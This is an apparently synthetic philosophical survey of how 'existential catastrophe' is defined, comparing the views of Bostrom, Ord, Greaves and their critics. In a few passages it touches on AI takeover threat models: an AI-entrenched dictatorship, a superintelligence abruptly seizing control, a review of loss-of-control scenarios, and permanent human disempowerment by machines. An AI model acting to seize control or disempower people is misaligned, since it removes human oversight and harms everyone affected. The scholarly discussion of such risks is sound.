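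People who use this definition do need to decide what is valuable. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one participant complained that the definition makes everything depend on the word "value", which people interpret in wildly different ways. For devout Christians, irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax might count as an existential catastrophe. A co-author replied that the report had deliberately left value subjective, and conceded that a definition limited to extinction would avoid the problem. The complaint is not a reason to go back to "potential", however, since Bostrom's "desirable future development" requires the same kind of judgement.

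### If humanity acts as well as it can

Greaves also considers measuring humanity's potential by the value people could expect if humanity took the best course of action open to it. The idea has some appeal, since a teacher can say that a student has great potential without predicting that she will use it.

Greaves thinks this measure would exclude many of the scenarios that people worry about, because bad behaviour is often what makes them catastrophic. Dictators, for example, are part of humanity, so if everyone acted as well as possible, they would give up power at once. By this measure, their takeover would not reduce humanity's potential.

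A defender of the measure could assume good conduct only from the dictators' subjects. This works if rebellion is hopeless whatever the subjects do. But suppose the regime would fall if everyone stopped obeying at once, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that people will ever manage this. Humanity's potential would still be 100 on the revised measure, although people will almost certainly never be free.

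The measure does distinguish losing an opportunity from wasting it. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* is about futures in which humanity keeps its potential but never fulfils it, for example by never leaving the solar system or never doing anything about the suffering of wild animals. The essay argues that such a future would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, and possibly worse. Drawing on a survey of quantitative predictions, it also estimates that the two are about equally likely.

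By Ord's definition, a disappointing future is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could have done better at any time. If a catastrophe is instead defined as a large loss of expected value, the answer depends on how suddenly the loss happens. Suppose people today have a 30 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 70 per cent chance of a disappointing one worth 10, for an expected value of 37. If humanity drifts gradually into the disappointing future, no single event may lower the expected value enough to count as a catastrophe. But if a change in culture suddenly left nearly everyone uninterested in anything better, expected value would drop from 37 to about 10, a loss of 73 per cent, even though people could still change their minds.

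### How large a loss is drastic

Greaves calls a loss large if it is close to what humanity would lose by going extinct. More exactly, she compares the drop in expected value if the event happens with the drop if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if its drop is more than a certain fraction of the drop from extinction. In symbols,

$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X]\bigr)$$

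$V$ is the value of a future, and $p$ are the probabilities people should assign on their present evidence. $p_C$ are the probabilities adjusted on the assumption that event $C$ happens, and $p_X$ are those adjusted on the assumption of immediate extinction. The threshold $\alpha$ is the fraction that counts as drastic. In the dictatorship example, the left side is 97.02. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the right side is 90, so the takeover qualifies.

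The comparison with extinction matters because a value scale, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every value in the example would make the free future worth 1,100, the dictatorship 1,002 and extinction 1,000. The futures themselves would be the same, but dividing the loss by the original expected value would now give a loss of only 9 per cent. Measured against extinction, the loss would still be 97 per cent.

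By this comparison, some fates could also be worse than extinction. If the dictatorship were worth −50, the loss from the takeover would be nearly one and a half times the loss from extinction.

However, the test fails for anyone who thinks extinction would be an improvement. Suppose the future has an expected value of −10 and extinction is worth 0. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the right side of the inequality is −5. An event that changes nothing produces a drop of 0, which is more than −5, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Extinction would not count, because it produces a drop of −10. Greaves restricts her definition to people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that others would need a different benchmark.

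She suggests 90 per cent as a threshold but considers 50 per cent reasonable too, since the concept is vague. The choice matters for some of the cases she wants to cover. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. If it left room for only a third as many people, living equally good lives, the loss would be 67 per cent on the total view. That would be an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

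Ord also left the threshold vague. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Losing the greater part might mean losing just over half, but if very little remains, the loss must be much larger. Convergence Analysis would make the stricter meaning explicit by referring to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

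A loss can be permanent without being drastic. Every year, the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently beyond human reach. But Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year and denies that it justifies a desperate rush to build spaceships. At that rate, a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of that potential. Forethought asks why people concerned about the long-term future should concentrate on drastic losses when smaller permanent improvements might be worth more in expectation. This question about priorities applies wherever the threshold for a drastic loss is set.

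### Learning about a catastrophe

To apply the inequality, people have to work out what the future would be worth if an event happened. If the event were extinction, they couldn't observe how their expectations changed afterward, because nobody would be left to have any. Greaves therefore needs a way of supposing that an event happens, and the obvious way has a strange result.

She imagines a dictatorship that has made itself permanent with the help of advanced AI. Only its inner circle knows. Everyone else lives badly, but a resistance movement has formed and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Then they learn that it is permanent. This is terrible news, but it seems wrong to call the discovery an existential catastrophe, because the regime was just as permanent the day before.

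Suppose that before the discovery people should think it 20 per cent likely that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime is again worth 2, and if the regime is not permanent the future is worth 90. The expected value is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 90 = 72.4$$

The usual way to account for an event is to condition on it, which means asking what people should believe once they learn it has happened. After the discovery, they should be almost certain that the regime is permanent, so the expected value falls from 72.4 to about 2. By this method, the discovery destroys 97 per cent of expected value and counts as an existential catastrophe.

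Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which considers what an event would cause and holds everything else fixed. Someone who sees a barometer fall should expect rain, but pushing the needle down will not make it rain. Similarly, finding a document about the regime's permanence does not make the regime permanent. Under imaging, the probability of a permanent regime stays at 20 per cent, and in the other 80 per cent of cases the document is misleading. The expected value remains 72.4, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. The takeover is still a catastrophe because it causes the loss of a free future.

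A participant in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* had raised the same problem using the example of a comet. If learning that a comet will hit the Earth counted as a catastrophe, people might seem to have a reason not to look for comets. Greaves does not think they would, because the search might also bring good news. In the example of the dictatorship, a thorough investigation has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a future worth 2 and an 80 per cent chance of revealing one worth 90. The average is 72.4, which is the value people expected before they looked. So calling the discovery a catastrophe would be an odd use of the word, but it need not lead anyone to a bad decision.

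The 2015 report's own solution was to use objective probabilities. If the comet is already on its way, finding out about it does not raise the objective probability of an impact. In the discussion, one of the authors admitted that it is hard to say what objective probabilities are, and suggested imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

Greaves considers a similar approach. If physics is deterministic at the smallest scale, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along, so at that scale no event can lower expected value. The approach would have to use chances from theories about larger things. President Kennedy, for instance, put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. But chemistry, psychology and political science might give different chances for the same event, and it is unclear which to use.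 Greaves finds this unhelpfully complicated and prefers probabilities based on evidence.

Defining catastrophe relative to evidence creates a problem for catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If people have known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then supposing in 2023 that it took over changes none of their probabilities, which seems to imply that the takeover was not a catastrophe. She replies that it was a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened. That seems adequate, provided people say which date they are judging from.

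### Judging by what actually happens

All these complications come from using probabilities. One could instead judge an event by the value it actually destroys. Greaves regards this as a reasonable alternative, but it also has odd results. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when people meet and which children are born. If a descendant of one of those children established a permanent global dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger would, on this approach, have been an existential catastrophe.

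If the definition required all the harm of a catastrophe to be part of the event itself, it would exclude its main examples, because most of the harm from a totalitarian takeover, or even from extinction, lies in the centuries that follow. This weakens the reply that helping the stranger only caused the catastrophe. The reply has some basis in how people use the word, since they call the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 a catastrophe partly because the deaths were part of the event.

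One could also exclude consequences that nobody could have predicted. Greaves points out that this is already close to defining catastrophes by expected value. She doesn't think counting the road crossing as a catastrophe would do any practical harm. Nobody could know in advance that helping the stranger was more dangerous than not helping, so nobody would have a reason to prevent the crossing.

### What counts as permanent

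An expected value test does not by itself require a loss to be permanent. Greaves illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century and tortures them throughout their lives. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200.

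If the future after 2200 is worth 100 and the torture is worth −100, the total is 0, the same as if humanity had died out immediately. The sadist's crime would then count as an existential catastrophe under this test, even though humanity would still have its whole future ahead of it in 2200. Greaves would exclude the case by requiring the loss to be permanent, because she wants the concept to focus on the dangers that people actually worry about, in which the harm lasts for the rest of the future. She does not mean that the crime is less bad than extinction.

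The sadist's crime could still count as a permanent loss, in the sense that in the year 3000 it will still be true that the crime destroyed a huge amount of value. To exclude the case, one has to ask at each date how much of the value still to come has been lost, and from 2200 onwards none has.

A permanence condition also seems to bring back the problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's definition. If people escape the dictatorship despite having only a 1 per cent chance, the loss was not permanent, so the takeover would not have been a catastrophe. Judging permanence by the evidence at the time of the takeover avoids this problem. On that evidence, people should expect a much worse future for every later century, whatever happens in the end.

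But this makes it harder to tell a catastrophe from a serious risk of one. Suppose an international crisis creates a 60 per cent chance of extinction. On the evidence available when it begins, the expected value of every later century falls by 60 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the start of the crisis is an existential catastrophe, even if negotiators end it two weeks later and nobody dies. A threshold of 90 per cent avoids this result unless extinction is almost certain. Greaves does not mention this reason to prefer the higher threshold.

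### Losses without a single event

Most of these definitions refer to an event. Ord writes that he uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", not for a combination of events that are bad when taken together. The event need not be sudden or look terrible. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that for slow disasters such as climate change, the catastrophe occurs at the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later.

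Ord also counts some events that cause no immediate suffering as existential catastrophes. An irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress would be one if humanity could achieve far more than it has. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at the time but may ruin the rest of the child's life. People might even want a future that destroys humanity's potential, such as a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion.

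The definition is harder to apply when no single event stands out. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. In a decisive scenario, a superintelligent machine abruptly kills everyone or takes control. In an accumulative scenario, many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and cyberattacks, gradually weaken political institutions, markets and public trust. Society might recover from any one of these harms, but once it is fragile enough, a modest shock could spread from one system to another and end in irreversible collapse.

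Kasirzadeh contrasts her accumulative scenario with Ord's definition, but the scenario still ends in a triggering event, which Ord could count as the point of no return. The scenario is a stronger challenge to the assumption that preventing an existential catastrophe means watching for one extraordinary event than it is to Ord's definition. It does not establish how likely an accumulative catastrophe is.

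Gradual loss is a harder case for a definition with a fixed threshold. Suppose three separate harms each destroy 40 per cent of the remaining expected value, so that it falls from 100 to 60, then to 36, then to 21.6. If the threshold is 50 per cent of the remaining value, none of the three counts as an existential catastrophe, although together they destroy 78 per cent of the original value. If a small shock then causes a permanent collapse to a state worth almost nothing, only the shock counts, even though it destroys about 21.6 of the original 100 units.

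Greaves's version based on objective chances can avoid this, because it compares expected value at two times instead of attributing the loss to one event. Measured from beginning to end, the three harms amount to one loss of 78 per cent. But the answer depends on the period one chooses, and over a long enough period, many unrelated misfortunes could count as a single catastrophe.

Convergence Analysis accepts that humanity could lose its potential slowly and without anyone noticing. It mentions a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which there may be no moment when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. "Existential decline" may be a clearer term for such cases. There might be no precise moment when recovery became impossible.

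### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also name the opposite of an existential catastrophe, a sudden rise in expected value. They call it an existential eucatastrophe, using a word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the unexpected happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one existential hope. In the example of the dictatorship, a successful escape raises expected value from 2.98 to 100. The takeover still counts as a catastrophe, but the eucatastrophe that followed made up for it.

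Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have made the planet's future far more valuable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible candidate. Future examples might include settling other planets.

Preventing catastrophes and seeking eucatastrophes are often the same activity. Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 if it settles other planets and 10 if it never does, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value is 55. Settling other planets would raise it by 45 and permanently failing to do so would lower it by 45, so anything that makes settlement more likely both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk.

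A catastrophe and a missed eucatastrophe are different things when one outcome is already nearly certain. Suppose settling other planets is worth 100 units, not settling them is worth 10, and the chance of settling them is 99 per cent. Expected value is then 99.1. Success would add less than one unit, which is hardly a eucatastrophe, but an event that ruled it out would destroy about 90 per cent of the value. The two also differ when the failure is not an event. If life never begins on a planet, it is more natural to say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen than that a catastrophe has been going on for billions of years.

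Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped the new term would encourage people to prepare the world for whatever obstacles come, as well as fight particular threats. Greaves finds the connection obscure, because if the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them is just another way of reducing existential risk. A participant in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* worried that people would each pursue their own idea of a eucatastrophe instead of cooperating to avoid disaster. The concern is fair, since people who disagree about the best future may still agree about many of the worst ones.

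### Five definitions compared

The table below applies five definitions to seven cases. The expected value column uses Greaves's preferred version, in which the loss must be permanent. The column also assumes that extinction would be very bad and that people judge permanence by the evidence available at the time.

The wording of Bostrom's definitions seems to exclude futures in which humanity keeps all its opportunities but never uses them, because nothing has destroyed humanity's potential. But some of these futures would fit his classes of shrieks and flawed realisations.

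If potential is measured by expected value, staying at today's level for ever may or may not be a drastic loss, depending on how valuable the future was expected to be. If today's level is worth 5 and the expected value of the future was 37, the loss is 86 per cent, which is drastic at a threshold of 50 per cent but not at 90. If the expected value was only 8, the loss is 38 per cent, which is not drastic at either threshold.

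| Case | Extinction only | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone next year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A global dictatorship that nobody can ever end | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity stays at today's level for ever | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it could have achieved far more | Depends on the future people could have expected |
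| Successors with good lives peacefully replace Homo sapiens | Depends on who counts as humanity | No | No | No, if they are moral agents | No |
| Humanity keeps its opportunities but never uses them | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Only if some event makes this outcome much more likely |
| Astronomical suffering that ends by 2200 | No | No | No | No | No, but yes if the loss need not be permanent |

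## Whether the concept should cover more than extinction

A definition limited to extinction would avoid most of the problems with potential, thresholds and permanence. But Greaves rejects it as too narrow, because people who study the worst effects of new technologies are at least as worried about some disasters that humanity would survive.

### What a definition limited to extinction leaves out

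In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild, and their descendants live as foragers for ever. Suppose ten million people could live this way, compared with the eight billion alive today, and that they would live as well and last as long as humanity would have without the disaster. On the total view, the collapse would then destroy almost 99.9 per cent as much value as extinction.

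This result depends on counting lives. Johann Frick, who thinks humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, could say that ten million foragers would preserve it. Someone who agrees with him might regret the collapse and still think extinction far worse. So caring about the future justifies the broad concept only if one also cares how many people live in that future, or what kind of lives they have.

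Counting only extinction can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 3 per cent. A worldwide surveillance system would cut it to 1 per cent by catching anyone who tried to build a doomsday weapon, but would create a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who counts only extinction should welcome the system. But if the tyranny would be 90 per cent as bad as extinction, the system raises the expected harm from 3 to 10 per cent of the harm of extinction. Jaspers had the same two dangers in mind when he compared the bomb with total rule. Ord told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

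The broad concept is also useful to people who do not see extinction as a loss, such as Benatar, who has good reason to fear a tyranny that keeps people suffering for a million years. Such people cannot use extinction as their standard for a large loss, but Greaves suggests another standard for some of them. If they think extinction would be no loss only because humans do so much harm to animals, they can leave animals out and ask how much of the value of human lives an event would destroy. By that standard, a permanent tyranny could still be an existential catastrophe.

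### Whose idea of potential

The best-known criticism of the broad concept came from within the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk was not yet fit for purpose. They published a version as a book chapter in 2024.

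The chapter describes a "techno-utopian approach", which Cremer and Kemp find in most of the field's influential writing. It combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view may be true, but they think it is risky to rely on one such view to determine which dangers threaten everyone.

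Cremer and Kemp give the example of a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp take this to imply that the two are morally equivalent, which they expect many people to find unintuitive.

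They overstate the problem slightly. Two events can belong to one category without being equally bad. They also write that Bostrom counts anything less than the full exploitation of available matter as failure, but his technological maturity is a capability that a civilisation may choose not to use. Still, calling stagnation an existential catastrophe implies at least that the loss is drastic, and whether it is drastic depends on what one values.

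Cremer and Kemp cite two estimates of how many lives the future could hold. One is $10^{16}$ or more if humanity never leaves the Earth. The other, by Bostrom, allows for $10^{58}$ happy lives if people's descendants spread through the universe and simulate conscious minds on computers. If all these lives count equally, a future with $10^{16}$ lives on Earth would contain only one part in $10^{42}$ of what was possible, which is hardly better than extinction. Someone who doubts that simulated minds would be conscious, or who doesn't think extra happy people make the world better, may see no loss at all. Someone who counts all the lives equally could agree with this person on every other fact about a sustainable future on Earth and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

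Émile Torres once defined existential risk in a way that left no room for such a disagreement, as any event that permanently stops people from exploiting a large part of their "cosmic endowment of negentropy" (roughly, the universe's supply of usable energy) to create astronomical amounts of what they value. The definition appears in *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021) by the humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods. Torres later became a fierce critic of this idea, and argued in magazine essays that fulfilling humanity's "potential" had come to mean replacing humans with posthumans, colonising space and filling it with simulated people. Schuster and Woods similarly complain that such definitions make a posthuman future an obligation rather than a choice.

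### The passage on "dysgenic" pressures

When "potential" means becoming posthuman, a decline in human intelligence can count as an existential risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a short passage on "'Dysgenic' pressures", a term from the eugenics movement for a supposed decline in a population's inherited quality. Bostrom considered whether advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people. He wrote that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children, and that if this went on long enough, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

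Bostrom listed this scenario but did not expect it to happen, and he gave several reasons. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though it was unclear how much of the rise reflected real gains in ability. Parents might soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. Human evolution was also far too slow to matter before other developments overtook it.

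Someone can reject the scenario and keep the definition, because the claim that fertility patterns are making people less intelligent is about causes. But the people in the scenario would be numerous and need not be unhappy or oppressed. They would suffer an existential catastrophe only because they could never become posthuman. A definition limited to extinction would give no reason to list this scenario, and neither would a broader one that covered only futures nearly everyone would dread.

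### Whether "potential" can be neutral

In *The Precipice*, Ord tried to avoid choosing between theories of value by leaving open what humanity's potential consists of. He proposed that people first reduce existential risk to a low level, which he called existential security, and then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what kind of future to aim for. Until then, people who want very different futures could cooperate, because all of them need humanity to keep its options open.

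The concern also doesn't depend on utilitarianism. According to the EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, Ord describes five moral foundations for it, which emphasise the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. For example, someone might oppose risking humanity's future because it would be reckless or betray earlier generations, without adding up any future happiness.

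Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell whether they have reached existential security until they know what they are trying to avoid, and that recognising a dystopia requires some idea of a good society. The permanent collapse into foraging that Ord describes is a disaster if humanity's potential lies in technology and space travel, but Cremer and Kemp do not see why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a future without industry. They also note that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on expansion into space. In this respect they prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition, because readers can at least see what they are being asked to accept.

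Cremer and Kemp write that protecting some options often means giving up others. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else may see faster progress as the danger. Ord wrote that if "we" reach safety, there will be time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are.

Cremer and Kemp illustrate this with Ord's policies on AI, which he ranks as the largest source of existential risk this century. They say his book recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development, and they see this as a sign either of techno-utopian values or of a belief that nobody can stop the technology. But someone who cared only about preventing extinction could also hold that belief and make the same recommendation, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of the definition.

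Their more general point is right, but it affects some catastrophes much more than others. Almost no theory of value approves of a regime that enslaves nearly everyone forever, so people can work to prevent one before any Long Reflection. Several of Ord's foundations also give reasons to oppose it, since it would harm people alive at the time and destroy freedoms their ancestors fought for. They give much weaker reasons to regret a comfortable future with no further technological progress. Counting permanent stagnation as a loss of "potential" is therefore not neutral between theories of value, though counting permanent slavery as one is fairly neutral.

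Cremer and Kemp come close to this conclusion. They suggest that it may be easier to describe dystopias that most theories would reject than to agree on humanity's potential. They also expect most people to agree that extinction is worth avoiding, but to disagree more about everything else. But people may agree more about avoiding some other catastrophes than about avoiding extinction. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about a third of participants did not call extinction within a century bad, and it would be surprising if as many were indifferent to being enslaved for ever.

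### Separating the science from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four areas:

- **Extinction ethics** asks whether and why human extinction would be bad.
- **Existential ethics** compares different forms of society, now and in the distant future, and could provide a basis for deciding which losses are existential.
- The study of **catastrophic risks** examines what makes global catastrophes more likely.
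- The study of **extinction risks** examines what makes human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes.

Researchers could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without first deciding how many future people matter. Cremer and Kemp do not claim that this would remove every value judgement, and they accept that the areas will sometimes overlap. For example, deciding whether a safety measure is proportionate requires both science and ethics.

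But none of the four areas obviously covers the probability of a permanent tyranny that killed few people. Existential ethics would cover how bad the regime was, not how likely it was to take power. The tyranny would not be an extinction risk, and might not be a catastrophic risk either, because definitions of global catastrophe usually require many deaths. Yet a researcher could estimate how likely a single government is to gain control of every army on Earth, which is as much an empirical question as the chance of a pandemic.

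Greaves considered whether to define existential catastrophe itself without evaluative terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested to her that this might have advantages. A descriptive definition might make the subject easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicitly evaluative language. It might also help people with different values talk to each other.

She was not persuaded. With a descriptive definition, people may agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, while an evaluative definition may leave them agreeing that existential catastrophes are terrible but not about which events qualify. She doesn't think either disagreement is clearly easier to work with. She also knows of no existing definition that is purely descriptive, apart from those based on premature extinction.

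Greaves would use the evaluative concept to choose which events to study, and researchers could then analyse each in more neutral terms. Her example is lock-in caused by AI. This approach achieves most of what Cremer and Kemp want from the separation they propose, and it still allows research on the probability of tyranny.

A descriptive definition still requires someone to choose what to describe. Even to define "human extinction", one must decide whether posthumans or conscious machines count as human. Cremer and Kemp count only *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing people what future they want. That is reasonable, but people who think the species itself is unimportant would choose differently.

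### Suffering from which humanity recovers

In 2002 Bostrom listed past disasters, including the world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, and wrote that for humanity as a whole even the worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His 2013 paper includes a graph of world population in the twentieth century, on which he says the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register.

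Schuster and Woods find Bostrom's standard callous because it does not count genocide or the enslavement of millions as existential if something called humanity carries on. They think this comes dangerously close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples for the sake of a tidy definition. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

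They also argue that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition because its perpetrators want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth and impose a new one. They quote Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian movements aim at "the transformation of human nature itself" and used the concentration camps as laboratories for it. On this account, people who lose all access to political life have lost their "existential condition" even if other people keep theirs.

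Bostrom would count a regime that remade humanity everywhere and for ever as an existential catastrophe, but most regimes with that ambition have fallen. The argument is stronger for peoples who did not survive, because the destruction of a people and its way of life is permanent. Someone who thinks each culture is irreplaceable may believe that every genocide takes away part of humanity's potential, but they would still need to show that the part is large enough for the loss to be drastic.

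A narrower definition would not answer Schuster and Woods's objection. If only extinction counted, every genocide in history would still fall outside the concept, and so would permanent worldwide enslavement. They object to having a special category for the loss of humanity's whole future, or to the idea that harms outside it matter less. The definition does not imply that those harms matter less. Bostrom did not use "endurable" to mean acceptable, and Greaves's imaginary sadist inflicts as much harm as extinction without causing an existential catastrophe.

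Bostrom's remark about ripples goes further than his definition requires. He claimed that past disasters had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone knows enough to say this, since whether a single global catastrophe can change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history. The Second World War is a difficult case for his claim because it led governments to build the atomic bomb, whose first test he regarded as the first existential risk that humans created.

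Ord calls such cases risk factors, meaning conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one. He told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. A war that humanity would survive can therefore matter for its long-term future as well as for its victims. Cremer and Kemp would prefer to go further and ask how much a given hazard raises the overall chance of extinction in a world with other weaknesses, rather than whether the hazard is existential.

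Schuster and Woods are more convincing when they criticize what the field reads. In March 2020 they repeated Bostrom's comparison of research on human extinction with research on dung beetles, and found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. They say that existential risk researchers have paid remarkably little attention to the research on genocide. That would be a strange omission for anyone worried about permanent tyranny, because that research examines how governments come to destroy whole populations and what has stopped them.

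### Whether anyone could measure the loss

A population is extinct when its numbers have fallen to zero, but there is no equally clear test for the loss of potential. Cremer and Kemp ask how severe, how likely to be permanent, and how probable overall such a loss must be before it counts as an existential risk. Without agreed answers, researchers who start from different assumptions can classify the same danger differently.

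Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. To compare the scenarios, they used economic damage as a stand-in for both how much harm each would do and how hard that harm would be to stop. Only 12 scenarios contained enough detail to estimate the damage, and four of these ended in human extinction.

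Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this method may be biased towards extinction, because the losses from extinction are unusually easy to calculate. They found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature, so the boundary they drew for it on their graph is only illustrative. They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

Economic damage would be a particularly bad measure of disempowerment. If machines made all the important decisions forever but kept people rich, total output might be higher than before, and the estimated damage could be zero. The method also doesn't settle how bad extinction is. The top of the scale is 550 trillion dollars, or about 69,000 dollars for each person now alive. People who agree that extinction has happened in a scenario could still think that figure far too low, because they disagree about value.

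Extinction is the only existential catastrophe that would leave nobody to observe it. Schuster and Woods complain that an event could meet Bostrom's standard only once no one remained to verify it, but people could watch a tyranny take power or a civilisation collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that, to show the loss was permanent, they would have to explain why recovery would remain impossible.

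Before a disaster, the two kinds of catastrophe differ less. Nobody has observed a human extinction or a permanent global tyranny, so nobody can estimate either probability by counting past cases. Ord told Fitch that researchers have to rely on the best available evidence and on reasoning that scientists find less comfortable. But forecasters can agree on what counts as extinction. For the other catastrophes, they would need to specify an observable event, such as one government controlling every army for fifty years, and then separately judge how likely it was to last for ever.

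### The word "existential"

Under the broad definition, humanity might number in the billions for millions of years after an existential catastrophe, even though "existential risk" sounds like a risk to humanity's existence. The subtitle of Bostrom's 2002 paper, "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards", encourages the narrower reading because extinction is the only hazard it specifies.

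Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. According to Cremer and Kemp, the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also covers collapses and dystopias that people would survive. If extinction made up half of the total, readers who misunderstood the figure would think extinction was twice as likely as Ord did. They might also think he disagreed with a forecaster who put the chance of extinction at one in twelve, when the two estimates would be the same.

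Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but she thinks it shows only that the broad concept should ideally have a different name, not that the concept is unnecessary. She also partly defends the term, arguing that the broad concept does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future for humanity. She keeps the word mainly because other writers already use it.

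The word "existential" also has an older philosophical sense, concerned with how people live and find meaning. When Schuster and Woods say that genocide attacks a people's "existential condition", they mean something closer to this than to the survival of the species. Part of their dispute with Bostrom therefore comes from using the word differently. Replacing it would make clear that he never claimed genocide was unimportant to the people it destroys, though it would not answer their charge of callousness.

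### How writers on AI use the terms

Statements and papers about AI use both the extinction-only concept and the broader one, sometimes under the same name. The AI statement of May 2023 mentioned only "extinction", so its signatories did not need to agree about humanity's potential. Taken literally, though, the statement does not cover a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, or a world in which people survive but machines make every important decision.

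Stix and colleagues use the broad term "existential catastrophe" but apply it narrowly. They use it for the upper limit of their scale, which they describe with Ord's phrase about the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But extinction is the only example they give of their most severe category, "Strict Loss of Control", and in the report's summary they describe the category as if it contained nothing else. Because they set disempowerment aside, a reader who knew Ord's definition would expect the report to cover more than it does.

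*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) has the broadest scope of the three, despite its narrow title. It distinguishes the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. It reserves "AI extinction risk" for biological extinction and uses "existential AI risk" for any outcome that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential. Handing decisions to machines does not count as disempowerment while people can still reclaim control. If they permanently lost every realistic way to do so, the result could count as an existential catastrophe under this definition, even if everyone remained healthy and prosperous.

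## Using the concept to set priorities: the maxipok rule

Near the end of his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called this rule maxipok.

Bostrom described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims besides preventing the worst disasters. He wanted it to correct a bias in how people try to do good. Many projects appeal to donors because they feel good to support, but preventing an existential catastrophe is an abstract goal, and the catastrophe has not yet hurt anyone. He hoped that people who worked on global safety would eventually get more credit. He also thought that in 2002 a million dollars could have made a vast difference to research on existential risks, but almost no difference if spent on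 world peace.

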